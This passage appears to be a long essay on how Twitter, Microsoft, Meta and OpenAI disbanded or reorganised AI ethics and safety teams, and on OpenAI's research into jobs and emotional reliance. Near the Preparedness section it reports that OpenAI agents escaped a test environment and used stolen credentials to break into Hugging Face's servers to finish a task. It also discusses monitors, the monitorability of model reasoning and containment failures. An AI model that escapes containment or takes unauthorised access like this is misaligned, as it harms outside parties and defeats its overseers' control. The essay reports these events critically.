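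Twitter said it knew what was happening but not why, and that it would have to find the cause before deciding whether to change anything. Within days, CSMaP's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021) suggested that the algorithm was treating mockery as a sign of interest. The ranking favours tweets that people are likely to respond to, and conservative politicians more often attracted large numbers of hostile replies.

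Only Twitter could have run this experiment, because it required withholding ranking from a random sample of the company's users for years. The result also gave politicians and journalists a reason to question the company's central product. Its publication is better evidence of the team's freedom than that of the cropping paper.

### All but one person

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. A former member of Chowdhury's team compared his arrival to a jumbo jet whose landing would close the runway to everyone else. Expecting trouble, the team had posted a paper on bias in content moderation three weeks earlier without waiting for peer review, according to Business Insider.

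On the evening of 3 November, members of the team began to learn that they had lost their jobs. Kristian Lum, a researcher on the team, wrote that Twitter had let go all but one of its members. Ortutay and O'Brien (2022) reported in *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs* that Twitter dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees in the same layoffs, and that Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

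Even cuts across Twitter would have left Chowdhury with about half her staff, but the company removed entire groups, including its human rights team and the engineers who made the site usable for disabled people. Yoel Roth, the head of safety and integrity, said that front-line moderators were the least affected. Trust and safety work therefore did better than research at first, but *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reported deeper cuts there two months later.

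Losses may explain why Twitter dismissed so many people, but not why it chose this team. Musk gave a reason for the layoffs as a whole, and Twitter did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions about the ethics researchers. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), Chowdhury said the team had worried about the change of leadership because some people saw ethics work as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. The team's record does not fit that suspicion well. Its best-known political finding was that Twitter's ranking helped the right, but the team also found no evidence that the software cropped photographs to women's bodies.

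### Thirty people, then seven, then none

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team peaked in 2020 at roughly 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles. Ethics and Society helped product designers apply them and wrote rules where none existed. It also invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do.

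In October 2022 a reorganisation left the team with about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained why in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and technology chief Kevin Scott were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company could do to society. Montgomery refused, saying the pressures remained the same.

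He also told the team that it was "evolving" and would not disappear, since more of its work would now happen inside product teams. Most of its members moved to other jobs at Microsoft. On 6 March 2023 he told the remaining members on a video call that the company was eliminating the team.

The recording is unusually direct evidence, because companies seldom give speed as a reason for shrinking an ethics team. It also shows that the pressure came before the public excitement about chatbots, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, more than a month after the reorganisation.

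One of the team's last projects concerned Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to generate images from text. Staff found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", could produce images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". In a memo, they warned that artists could lose income and that artists' complaints would damage Microsoft's brand. They also questioned OpenAI's decision to give users full ownership of the images they made.

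The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and building a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts may be accurate, since the company could have made other changes. The team wrote the memo for executives who cared about the brand, so it can't have lost the argument simply because it ignored the business.

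In response to news of the closure, Microsoft said it had spent six years adding people to its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI to put its principles into practice. Even without Ethics and Society, it had three groups working on the risks of AI. Responsible AI work therefore continued at Microsoft, but the company lost a small group whose members saw their job as asking what a product would do to society, and who had sometimes asked before any rule required it.

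### Two teams at Meta

Meta's Responsible Innovation team began in 2018, when the company was still called Facebook. Its roughly two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, consulted academics, privacy specialists and users about the harm new products might do. Meta disbanded the team in September 2022. Taylor (2022) reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that most members would get other jobs at the company, but that Meta did not guarantee one to everybody.

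In July Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since it went public, and its shares had lost more than half their value since January. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had warned that teams would shrink. Meta's own explanation was that it remained committed to the team's goals but thought teams for specific issues would serve them better than one central team, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*.

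The second team, Responsible AI, worked on issues such as fairness and privacy in Meta's algorithms. It published more than 20 "system cards" explaining how Facebook and Instagram choose what to recommend. The team started in 2020 with 30 people, grew to nearly 40 and had shrunk to about 25 by October 2023. By then its work had shifted towards legal compliance, and one insider described the new aim as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". The staffing figures come from Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a partly AI-written summary of Business Insider's reporting, so they are only a rough guide.

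In autumn 2023, Meta wrote in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* that it continued to invest in its Responsible AI team. Within weeks, it had split the team up. Most of the staff joined the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to build products, and the others went to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict. A spokesman said the changes would help the company "better scale to meet our future needs", The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* reported. Meta also said it wanted the staff closer to its core products.

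Meta (2022) had already given that explanation in June 2022, before the bad results and before ChatGPT, when it announced that it would hand most of its AI work to product groups because a central organisation found it hard to get its methods into products. The same reorganisation moved Responsible AI to the company's Social Impact team. Kashyap Kompella, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, saw some sense in putting ethics staff near engineers but thought companies also needed a separate layer to oversee risk and compliance. Meta's staff could now catch a problem earlier, but they belonged to a group meant to release generative AI products.

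### Owner, money or speed

The table lists the cuts alongside the layoffs at each company. Microsoft appears twice because it shrank its team and then closed it five months later, giving a different reason each time.

| Team | What happened to the staff | Layoffs across the company | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation, September 2022 | Most of about two dozen were due to get other jobs | 11,000 people, or 13 percent, two months later | Teams for specific issues work better |
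| Microsoft, Ethics and Society, October 2022 | About seven stayed and most of the others moved | The 10,000 job cuts came later | Pressure to release OpenAI's models |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics, November 2022 | All but one lost their jobs | About half of 7,500 people | Losses of over $4 million a day, for the layoffs as a whole |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society, March 2023 | The last seven or so lost their jobs | 10,000 people, or under 5 percent | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI do the work |
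| Meta, Responsible AI, November 2023 | Most moved to generative AI | Large layoffs had come earlier | Staff should be closer to core products |

In every case, the team fared far worse than the company around it. Fortune (2023) reported that AI ethics teams were among the first to be cut when technology companies sought efficiency, although Microsoft, Meta and Google all told the magazine that ethics remained a cornerstone of their AI research. But large layoffs often remove whole teams, including ones unrelated to ethics. Meta's cuts in November 2022 also eliminated Probability, a 50-person research group that worked on machine-learning infrastructure, VentureBeat reported. Without figures for all small research teams, nobody can tell how much worse ethics teams did than others of their size.

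Cost cutting is the weakest explanation for moves in which people kept their jobs, because the company still paid their salaries. It fits the last Microsoft layoffs better, but the savings were tiny. At half a million dollars each, seven people would have cost $3.5 million a year. Microsoft told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion of annual revenue, so a delay to the new Bing could have cost far more than the team did.

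General layoffs can still be part of the cause, since executives who have to make cuts must decide what matters least. When Microsoft announced 10,000 job losses in January 2023, Nadella said it would keep hiring in "key strategic areas", according to IBTimes' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* (2023). By then, Microsoft's strategy was to put OpenAI's models into its products. Cost cutting reduced the number of jobs, and the race to release AI determined who got those that remained.

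Twitter is the clearest case of a team being cut because of a change of owner. The company was losing money, but it had no chatbot to release quickly, and the team was gone about a week after Musk arrived. At Microsoft, judging by the recording, pressure to move fast was the main cause of the first cut. Meta's first closure looks mostly like a response to falling revenue, together with a preference for decentralised work that the company had already announced. Its second closure fits the chatbot race better, because most of the staff went straight to the group building generative AI. According to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025), Meta's 2023 reshuffle of its AI teams was also meant to speed up its work.

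None of these causes depended on an executive believing that extinction mattered more than discrimination, and no company said it was moving the money to catastrophic-risk work.

### What oversight is left

Outside researchers have continued some of the Twitter team's work on the timeline. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined feeds from February 2023, three months after the layoffs, and found that right-leaning accounts still gained more from the ranking. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and attention from Musk. This supports the idea that the algorithm rewards agitating posts, whatever their politics. It also points to the owner's influence, which the 2021 study could not have found because it predated Musk's purchase of the company.

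For the 2024 US election, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used fake accounts with left-wing, right-wing or balanced interests. The ranking mostly showed the partisan accounts more posts from their own side. Such studies can reveal a pattern, but they lack Twitter's control group of nearly two million daily users, and a fake account can only approximate what a real person sees. They also depend on outsiders noticing a problem after it has reached the public, whereas Chowdhury's team could look at the code and ask the engineers to change it.

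In May 2025 Meta divided its AI product organisation into smaller teams, again to speed up development. It said it would cut no jobs, but the former Responsible AI staff who had moved closer to the products in 2023 could easily have been given new managers and new priorities. Any oversight they provide is much harder for the public to follow than the work of a named team.

Microsoft has kept the most visible structure. It has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, and in September 2026 it published its third annual account of its oversight (Lagonsin, 2026, *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*). Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses" in the year to June, and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, about ten each working day.

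Some of this is social-impact work under another name. Microsoft now has a policy on sensitive interactions, which covers self-harm and emotional dependence on chatbots, and its researchers study which designs help people rely on AI appropriately. The company has also extended its rules for frontier models to cover loss of control. Enforcing a written standard gives its reviewers more authority than a team that can only persuade. But the number of reviews does not show how often a reviewer delayed a product, and a review against a standard may miss harms that the standard does not yet mention, which Ethics and Society used to look for.

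## OpenAI's teams for long-term risk, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI dissolved three teams with long-term remits between May 2024 and February 2026, and newspapers and the company disagree about whether it has dissolved a fourth. It did this although its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits humanity. Its leaders have also warned publicly that such systems could be catastrophic. The teams that Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta broke up mostly studied harm from products people were already using. Research on more distant dangers rarely makes a product on sale look bad, so if commercial pressure ended those companies' teams, one might expect OpenAI's to have lasted longer.

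### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. They gave themselves four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The usual training methods rely on people judging a model's answers, so these methods fail once people can't tell good answers from bad ones. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and have it do much of the remaining research.

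No superintelligence existed to test, so in one experiment the team used a weak model to stand in for human supervisors and a stronger model to stand in for the superintelligence. A model at the level of GPT-2 labelled examples, making many mistakes, and the team then trained GPT-4 on those labels. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 performed much better than the weak model, even though it could have learned to copy its mistakes. It reached a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was worse than it would have done with correct labels. The results were poorer when the models had to learn which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to the real problem of supervising a superintelligence.

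OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for such work over the four years. The promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more chips. OpenAI did not say whether the team would get that 20% every year or only once, spread over the four years.

Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that this grew to 1,000 units by the fourth year. OpenAI could arguably have kept its promise by giving the team either 20 units every year or 20 units once, spread evenly over the four years. In the fourth year, the first option would give the team 2 percent of the total, and the second would give it 5 units, or half a percent.

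The team reportedly got less than it expected, however the 20 percent was calculated. Days after Leike left, Fortune reported that the team had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Fortune cited about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work. Neither they nor the company could easily prove their case without an agreed way to calculate the 20 percent. But Leike publicly confirmed part of the report, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do.

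### Why Leike left

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. As a board member, Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the job within days. Sutskever's resignation may therefore have had little to do with chips.

Leike gave his reasons publicly. Fortune (2024) quoted him as writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. The subjects he listed as neglected included security, monitoring, alignment and societal impact. The head of the industry's best-known long-term team therefore thought OpenAI was giving too little support to social-impact work as well as to his own, which is hard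 to reconcile with the idea that long-term researchers had taken the social-impact teams' budget.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year after announcing it, and described the change as integrating its members more deeply across the company's research. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research. In August he left for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, where Leike already worked.

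Fortune (2024) named seven more safety researchers who had left by then. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that spring, told the magazine that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His totals are estimates from a critic who no longer worked there, but the named departures alone are a large part of such a small group.

OpenAI continued alignment research and kept hiring for it, but it disbanded the separate team to which it had publicly promised a specific quantity of chips. Outsiders therefore lost the only figure they could have used to measure the company's commitment.

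### AGI Readiness

The next team OpenAI split up was AGI Readiness, a policy group led by Miles Brundage, who announced the breakup and his own departure in October 2024. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) described the group as thinking about policies to help both the company and society at large. The group's economists went to the company's new chief economist, and its other members went to various teams.

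His farewell post said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. It added that the world was not ready either, that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find this controversial, and that being ready now was a different question from being on track to be ready in time. Many people remember the first statement, which *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), from the website Intelligibberish, quotes in its list of departures, and on its own it makes his exit look like a protest.

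Brundage gave milder reasons for leaving than Leike did. He said he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI and wanted to work on problems that affected the whole industry. He also thought it was hard to be impartial about a company while working for it, and he wanted to publish more freely. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's writing from so many angles, that he could not publish on all the subjects he thought important. He accepted that companies need some limits on publication, and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him.

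Brundage's complaint resembles the one at Google, though OpenAI's methods were gentler. Google tried to stop a particular paper, whereas Brundage described a general slowing that eventually made an outside job more useful to him. Nobody has reported that OpenAI was short of money for his team or wanted its members to leave. A policy group needs few chips, so the shortage of them that was Superalignment's main problem would not have affected it much. It needed permission to speak, and the company's growing fame made that harder to give.

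### What Mission Alignment did

In February 2026 Platformer revealed that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Several writers took Mission Alignment for a second Superalignment team. Intelligibberish called it "the second dedicated alignment team OpenAI has eliminated", and Gizmodo wrote more cautiously that it seemed to have been Superalignment's successor.

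The evidence suggests that OpenAI's mission alignment team was not a successor to the team that was supposed to use a fifth of the company's computing power. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. When Altman announced it that September, he said that its head, Joshua Achiam, would work across the company to "get all pieces (and culture) right" for that mission. That describes a job of talking to colleagues rather than training models. The team also had only seven people, which would have been very small for a successor.

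The confusion comes from the word "alignment", which here meant keeping the company true to its purpose. Closing the team removed a group whose job was to ask whether OpenAI as a whole was still doing what it had promised. It did not cut technical alignment research, and counting it as such a cut overstates OpenAI's retreat from that work. Achiam became "chief futurist" and left OpenAI in July.

### Safety moves into research

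That same month, OpenAI reorganised the staff who did most of its practical safety work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Wired report on a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title expanded to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain would temporarily replace him.

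Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024. His work included model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and "rule-based rewards", which train a model to follow written safety rules by scoring its replies against them. This work covered much more than distant risks, because such methods shape what every ChatGPT user sees.

Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. The repetition matters more than the individual change, because safety staff whose reporting line changes every year or so have to keep winning over new managers. It is unclear from Stan's account why Heidecke left or what he thought of the merger, so his departure is weak evidence that the merger was a mistake.

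### Whether Preparedness still exists

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to work out whether its models could cause catastrophes and to design ways of containing them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report in The Next Web, with the explanation that the company was streamlining before selling shares to the public. The next day a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web added the denial to the article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

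The newspaper's and OpenAI's accounts agree about more than the headlines suggest. Both describe specialists who each handled one kind of danger, and nobody appears to have lost a job. In the newspaper's account, senior staff in existing teams had taken charge of areas including biology and hacking. In OpenAI's, "strong research leaders" covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself, and all of them reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety.

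They disagree about whether those people still form a team, and the disagreement is partly about wording. OpenAI could truthfully deny having disbanded anything if it kept the name, the meetings and the budget while the specialists worked in different groups. But the reply did not name anyone in charge of Preparedness as a whole, although OpenAI had advertised for a head of Preparedness as recently as December 2025. Without a head, the arrangement both sides describe looks more like embedded work under a shared manager than a separate team.

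Earlier that summer, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They were looking for information they needed to finish a task. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI broke up its catastrophic-risk team weeks after the sort of incident the team existed to prevent. But the breach happened under the old structure, so it doesn't show that the reorganisation was wrong.

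### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company's first statement, obtained by AFP, accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". AFP also reported, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), that the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

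That organisation was probably METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. A week later, OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the firings with METR or the breach (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI has not published the details.

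Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In the letter and their social media posts, they describe three quite different cases.

| Researcher | Explanation for the dismissal | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him verbally that it was the way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the rules during the investigation |
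| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | He believes the three put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | In his work with other companies, he removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |

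Balesni's work with other companies concerned "monitorability". Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Some new designs would make that reasoning harder to read. Balesni was trying to get rival companies to agree not to make it any harder to read, which requires telling them something about one's own models. In September The Information had published a story about such a design at OpenAI. All three deny being the story's source and point out that it damaged their own efforts. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

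OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Some evidence supports this. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on slowing the pace of AI development. If speaking out were enough to get someone fired, OpenAI could have fired hundreds of people. Korbak had also written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

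But both explanations can be true. At Google, Margaret Mitchell may have broken a security rule and also been an unwelcome critic, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against people it finds difficult. I think Achiam, by then a former employee, made the most useful comment. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, reported that he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets, but that he thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information OpenAI accused them of mishandling. Giving away the design of an unreleased model would be very different from telling an auditor too much about an accident the auditor was investigating.

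The uncertainty itself does harm. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI staff have to answer those evaluators' questions, and after Korbak's dismissal a cautious employee might refer every question to a lawyer. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outsiders, which the company could do without conceding anything about the firings.

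### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson's departure, which became public two days after the dismissals, was a separate event. He resigned and gave his reasons in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that TechCrunch covered the essay and reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals.

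Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of the current version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases. He criticized the way the company works more than any particular rule. OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, a method it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson argued that this guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable.

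One of Robinson's examples came after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI had already tightened its security. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a long summary of his essay on the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, reports that a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down. A person stopped the run two and a half hours later. An engineer at a nuclear plant would expect the alarm to trigger the shutdown. Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing a reactor meltdown or the collapse of a financial system.

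He proposed that AI companies borrow much more from industries that have long dealt with disasters, including layers of protection that still work when someone makes a mistake. He also proposed that, before building markedly more powerful systems, they develop a science that can establish whether a model will behave safely when nobody is watching. He doubted that the push for either would come from inside the companies, because everyone there was too busy rushing to the next release.

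OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, The News International reported in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Some online commenters wanted departing staff to disclose how many shares they had sold before raising ethical concerns. That is a fair question about motives, but Robinson's finances don't change how alarming the two and a half hours are.

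Robinson's account also suggests that a safety team's survival may not be enough. He had a recognised job, wrote the company's main safety document and got his reports published with each release, but he still thought the company moved too fast for that work to be sufficient.

### One team or several specialists

OpenAI has defended embedding safety work in other teams since it broke up Superalignment, when it said deeper integration would help it meet its safety goals. Its 2026 defense also cites expertise, with a specialist in charge of each danger and one head of safety above them.

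Much of this makes sense for alignment. Training produces a model's habits, so the people who want to change those habits have to work on training. Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra models, which he could hardly have done without knowing how his colleagues had built them. Rule-based rewards are useless until someone puts them into a training run. Embedding might even have helped with Superalignment's shortage of chips, because a safety experiment that is part of developing the next model can draw on that model's budget. As a separate team, Superalignment had to ask for its own budget, which it did repeatedly.

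Specialists have advantages too. It takes a biologist to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but that biologist may be of little use in judging whether the model can break into a bank's computers.

Constantin objects that no single team now looks at the risks as a whole. The Hugging Face breach shows why this could matter. The agents hacked a company, which is a matter for the cybersecurity lead. They did it to finish a task, though nobody had asked them to hack anything, which is an alignment problem. They also got out of a test environment, which is a containment failure. Each specialist could correctly report that their own part was under control while the combination was dangerous. OpenAI's framework also covers models that undermine their own safeguards, a danger that doesn't fit neatly under biology, hacking or self-improvement.

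OpenAI could answer that other people have an overview. Jain receives all the specialists' reports. The letter from Korbak and colleagues went to a Safety and Security Committee, a Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, which suggests that several bodies have an overview too. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with the cleaning robot, joined the Safety and Security Committee in September. OpenAI could also point out that the single Preparedness team did not prevent the breach.

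These bodies depend on what reaches them, though. A committee can reject a weak safety report, but it is less likely to notice a test that nobody ran because each specialist thought it was someone else's job. A team with its own staff and computing power can run that test itself. Jain could have such tests run if she has spare staff who don't belong to any one specialism. Under the July arrangement, she would have to get them from Glaese, who also has research to deliver.

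## OpenAI's research on jobs, advertising and users' wellbeing

OpenAI's long-term teams worked mainly on dangers from models the company had not yet built. Other OpenAI researchers study people who already use ChatGPT, and their findings can cost the company money. For example, governments may want to regulate or tax ChatGPT if it replaces office workers, and if its heaviest users are lonely, the obvious remedy is for them to use it less.

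### The economists' complaint

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 and joined METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face breach. He explained why in a farewell message to colleagues, which Wired reported in December. He wrote that the economic research team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other member of the team had left. Unnamed sources told Wired that OpenAI had become wary of publishing work on job losses and preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

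OpenAI's economists reported to Aaron Chatterji, the chief economist, who reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes Lehane as an expert on damage control who once worked for President Clinton. This arrangement was awkward because bad news about jobs went to the executive who had to defend OpenAI to politicians. The reporting line can matter even if nobody falsifies a result, because a team can produce research that helps the company just by choosing favorable questions.

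OpenAI denied suppressing anything, and a spokesperson said it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff he did not want them to avoid hard subjects. But he added that OpenAI was "not just a research institution" and that people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes". He may have meant that researchers should propose remedies along with problems, though a researcher who had found a problem but no remedy could have taken his remarks as advice to wait.

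The evidence is weaker than for Google's "Stochastic Parrots" paper, because nobody has publicly identified an economics paper that OpenAI blocked or a result that it cut. Cunningham's complaint has some support from Brundage, who left a year earlier and whose group had included some of the economists. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage gave "more freedom to publish" as a reason for leaving. The two departures suggest that OpenAI's review process discouraged unwelcome work, but they don't show that it suppressed a finding.

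### What the economists published next

Four months after Wired's article, OpenAI published *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026). The study sorted 921 American occupations using three main questions: whether AI can do much of the work, whether the job still needs a person, as nursing does, and whether customers will buy enough extra to keep the same number of people employed if AI makes the work cheaper.

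The answer to the last question can determine whether AI adds or removes jobs. Suppose AI lets a design firm do each job with 10 percent less labour and charge 10 percent less. The firm will need more designers if customers then order 15 percent more work, but fewer if they order only 4 percent more.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Why jobs fall into it |
|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | AI can do much of the work, few tasks need a person, and extra demand may not make up the difference |
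| Will reorganise | 24% | The job still needs people, but probably fewer of them |
| Grow with AI | 12% | Lower prices may create enough extra work |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear pressure in the short term |

Employment may fall in the first two groups, which together cover 42 percent of jobs, or more than 60 million people. Richmond warned that the groups were not forecasts. The press mostly reported a smaller number, the 18 percent of jobs at relatively higher risk. An article on Morningstar wrote "just 18%" and described the study as a rebuttal of gloomier predictions. Axios, which saw the study first, reported in *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) that workers in the most vulnerable jobs were already using AI for three times as many of their tasks as other workers. Richmond did not know what jobs the users had. The study matched ChatGPT conversations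 to tasks and tasks to occupations, so a shopkeeper doing her own accounts would have counted towards bookkeeping.

The estimates are rough. Richmond asked GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's models, which jobs need a person and how much demand would respond to lower prices. The study calls the model's answers "largely consistent" with published research, but for teachers it cites a published estimate of 0.72, while the model's estimates were between 0.3 and 0.45. If the model's estimates are wrong, the error makes the outlook for teachers look worse, so it hardly suggests that OpenAI adjusted the numbers to reassure people.

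In September 2026 the team examined more than 1.5 million work messages from American users, looking for tasks outside people's usual occupations, such as a marketer writing code. It also followed about 6,200 employees from April to July. Outside tasks they had tried before grew from 13.1 to 25.9 percent of their work with AI. Part of that rise is probably due to the fact that the list of tasks a person has tried can only get longer. The better evidence is that someone who used AI for an outside task one month had a 23.6 percent chance of doing so again the next month, compared with 8.4 percent for similar workers who had not.

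OpenAI called the study *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026). 财联社, a Chinese financial news service, asked in its headline whether workers had ended up with more to do without noticing (*OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？*, 2026). Chat messages can't settle which description is better, since they don't show whether anyone's pay or hours changed. OpenAI published the study on its website under "Global Affairs", the name of Lehane's department, which is at least consistent with Cunningham's complaint.

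OpenAI has since given outsiders more data and research to work with. In October it released *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), which has data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. It also supports projects by economists at universities including Chicago, Berkeley and Yale. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* lists layoffs and the distribution of economic power among the team's subjects. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, examined what clients hire people to do. OpenAI's summary mentions "shifting demand" and larger budgets for AI-related projects. The shift could include a fall in demand for some workers, but a reader would have to open the full report to find out which ones.

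This is a substantial amount of research, even though members of the team complained of silence. OpenAI seems more likely to have preferred reassuring questions and headlines than to have banned the subject. A study of whether companies that adopt ChatGPT later hire fewer young people would be a harder test of its openness. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and OpenAI has usage records that could help explain why.

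### Four weeks with a chatbot

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. In one, Jason Phang and colleagues surveyed over 4,000 users and used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations without researchers having to read them. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

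The other study was a randomised trial in which Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person a version (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a topic (personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked).

The voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to depend less on the chatbot. In every group, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people.

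The last result is the most worrying for the company and the hardest to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topics, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may simply talk to ChatGPT more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether people would have been better off without one. The trial also lasted four weeks, which is a short time for friendships to change.

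Even so, OpenAI helped run and publish a study that linked heavy use of its main product to loneliness. Strauss and colleagues, whose survey ended that same month, had found no such company papers.

### Users in distress

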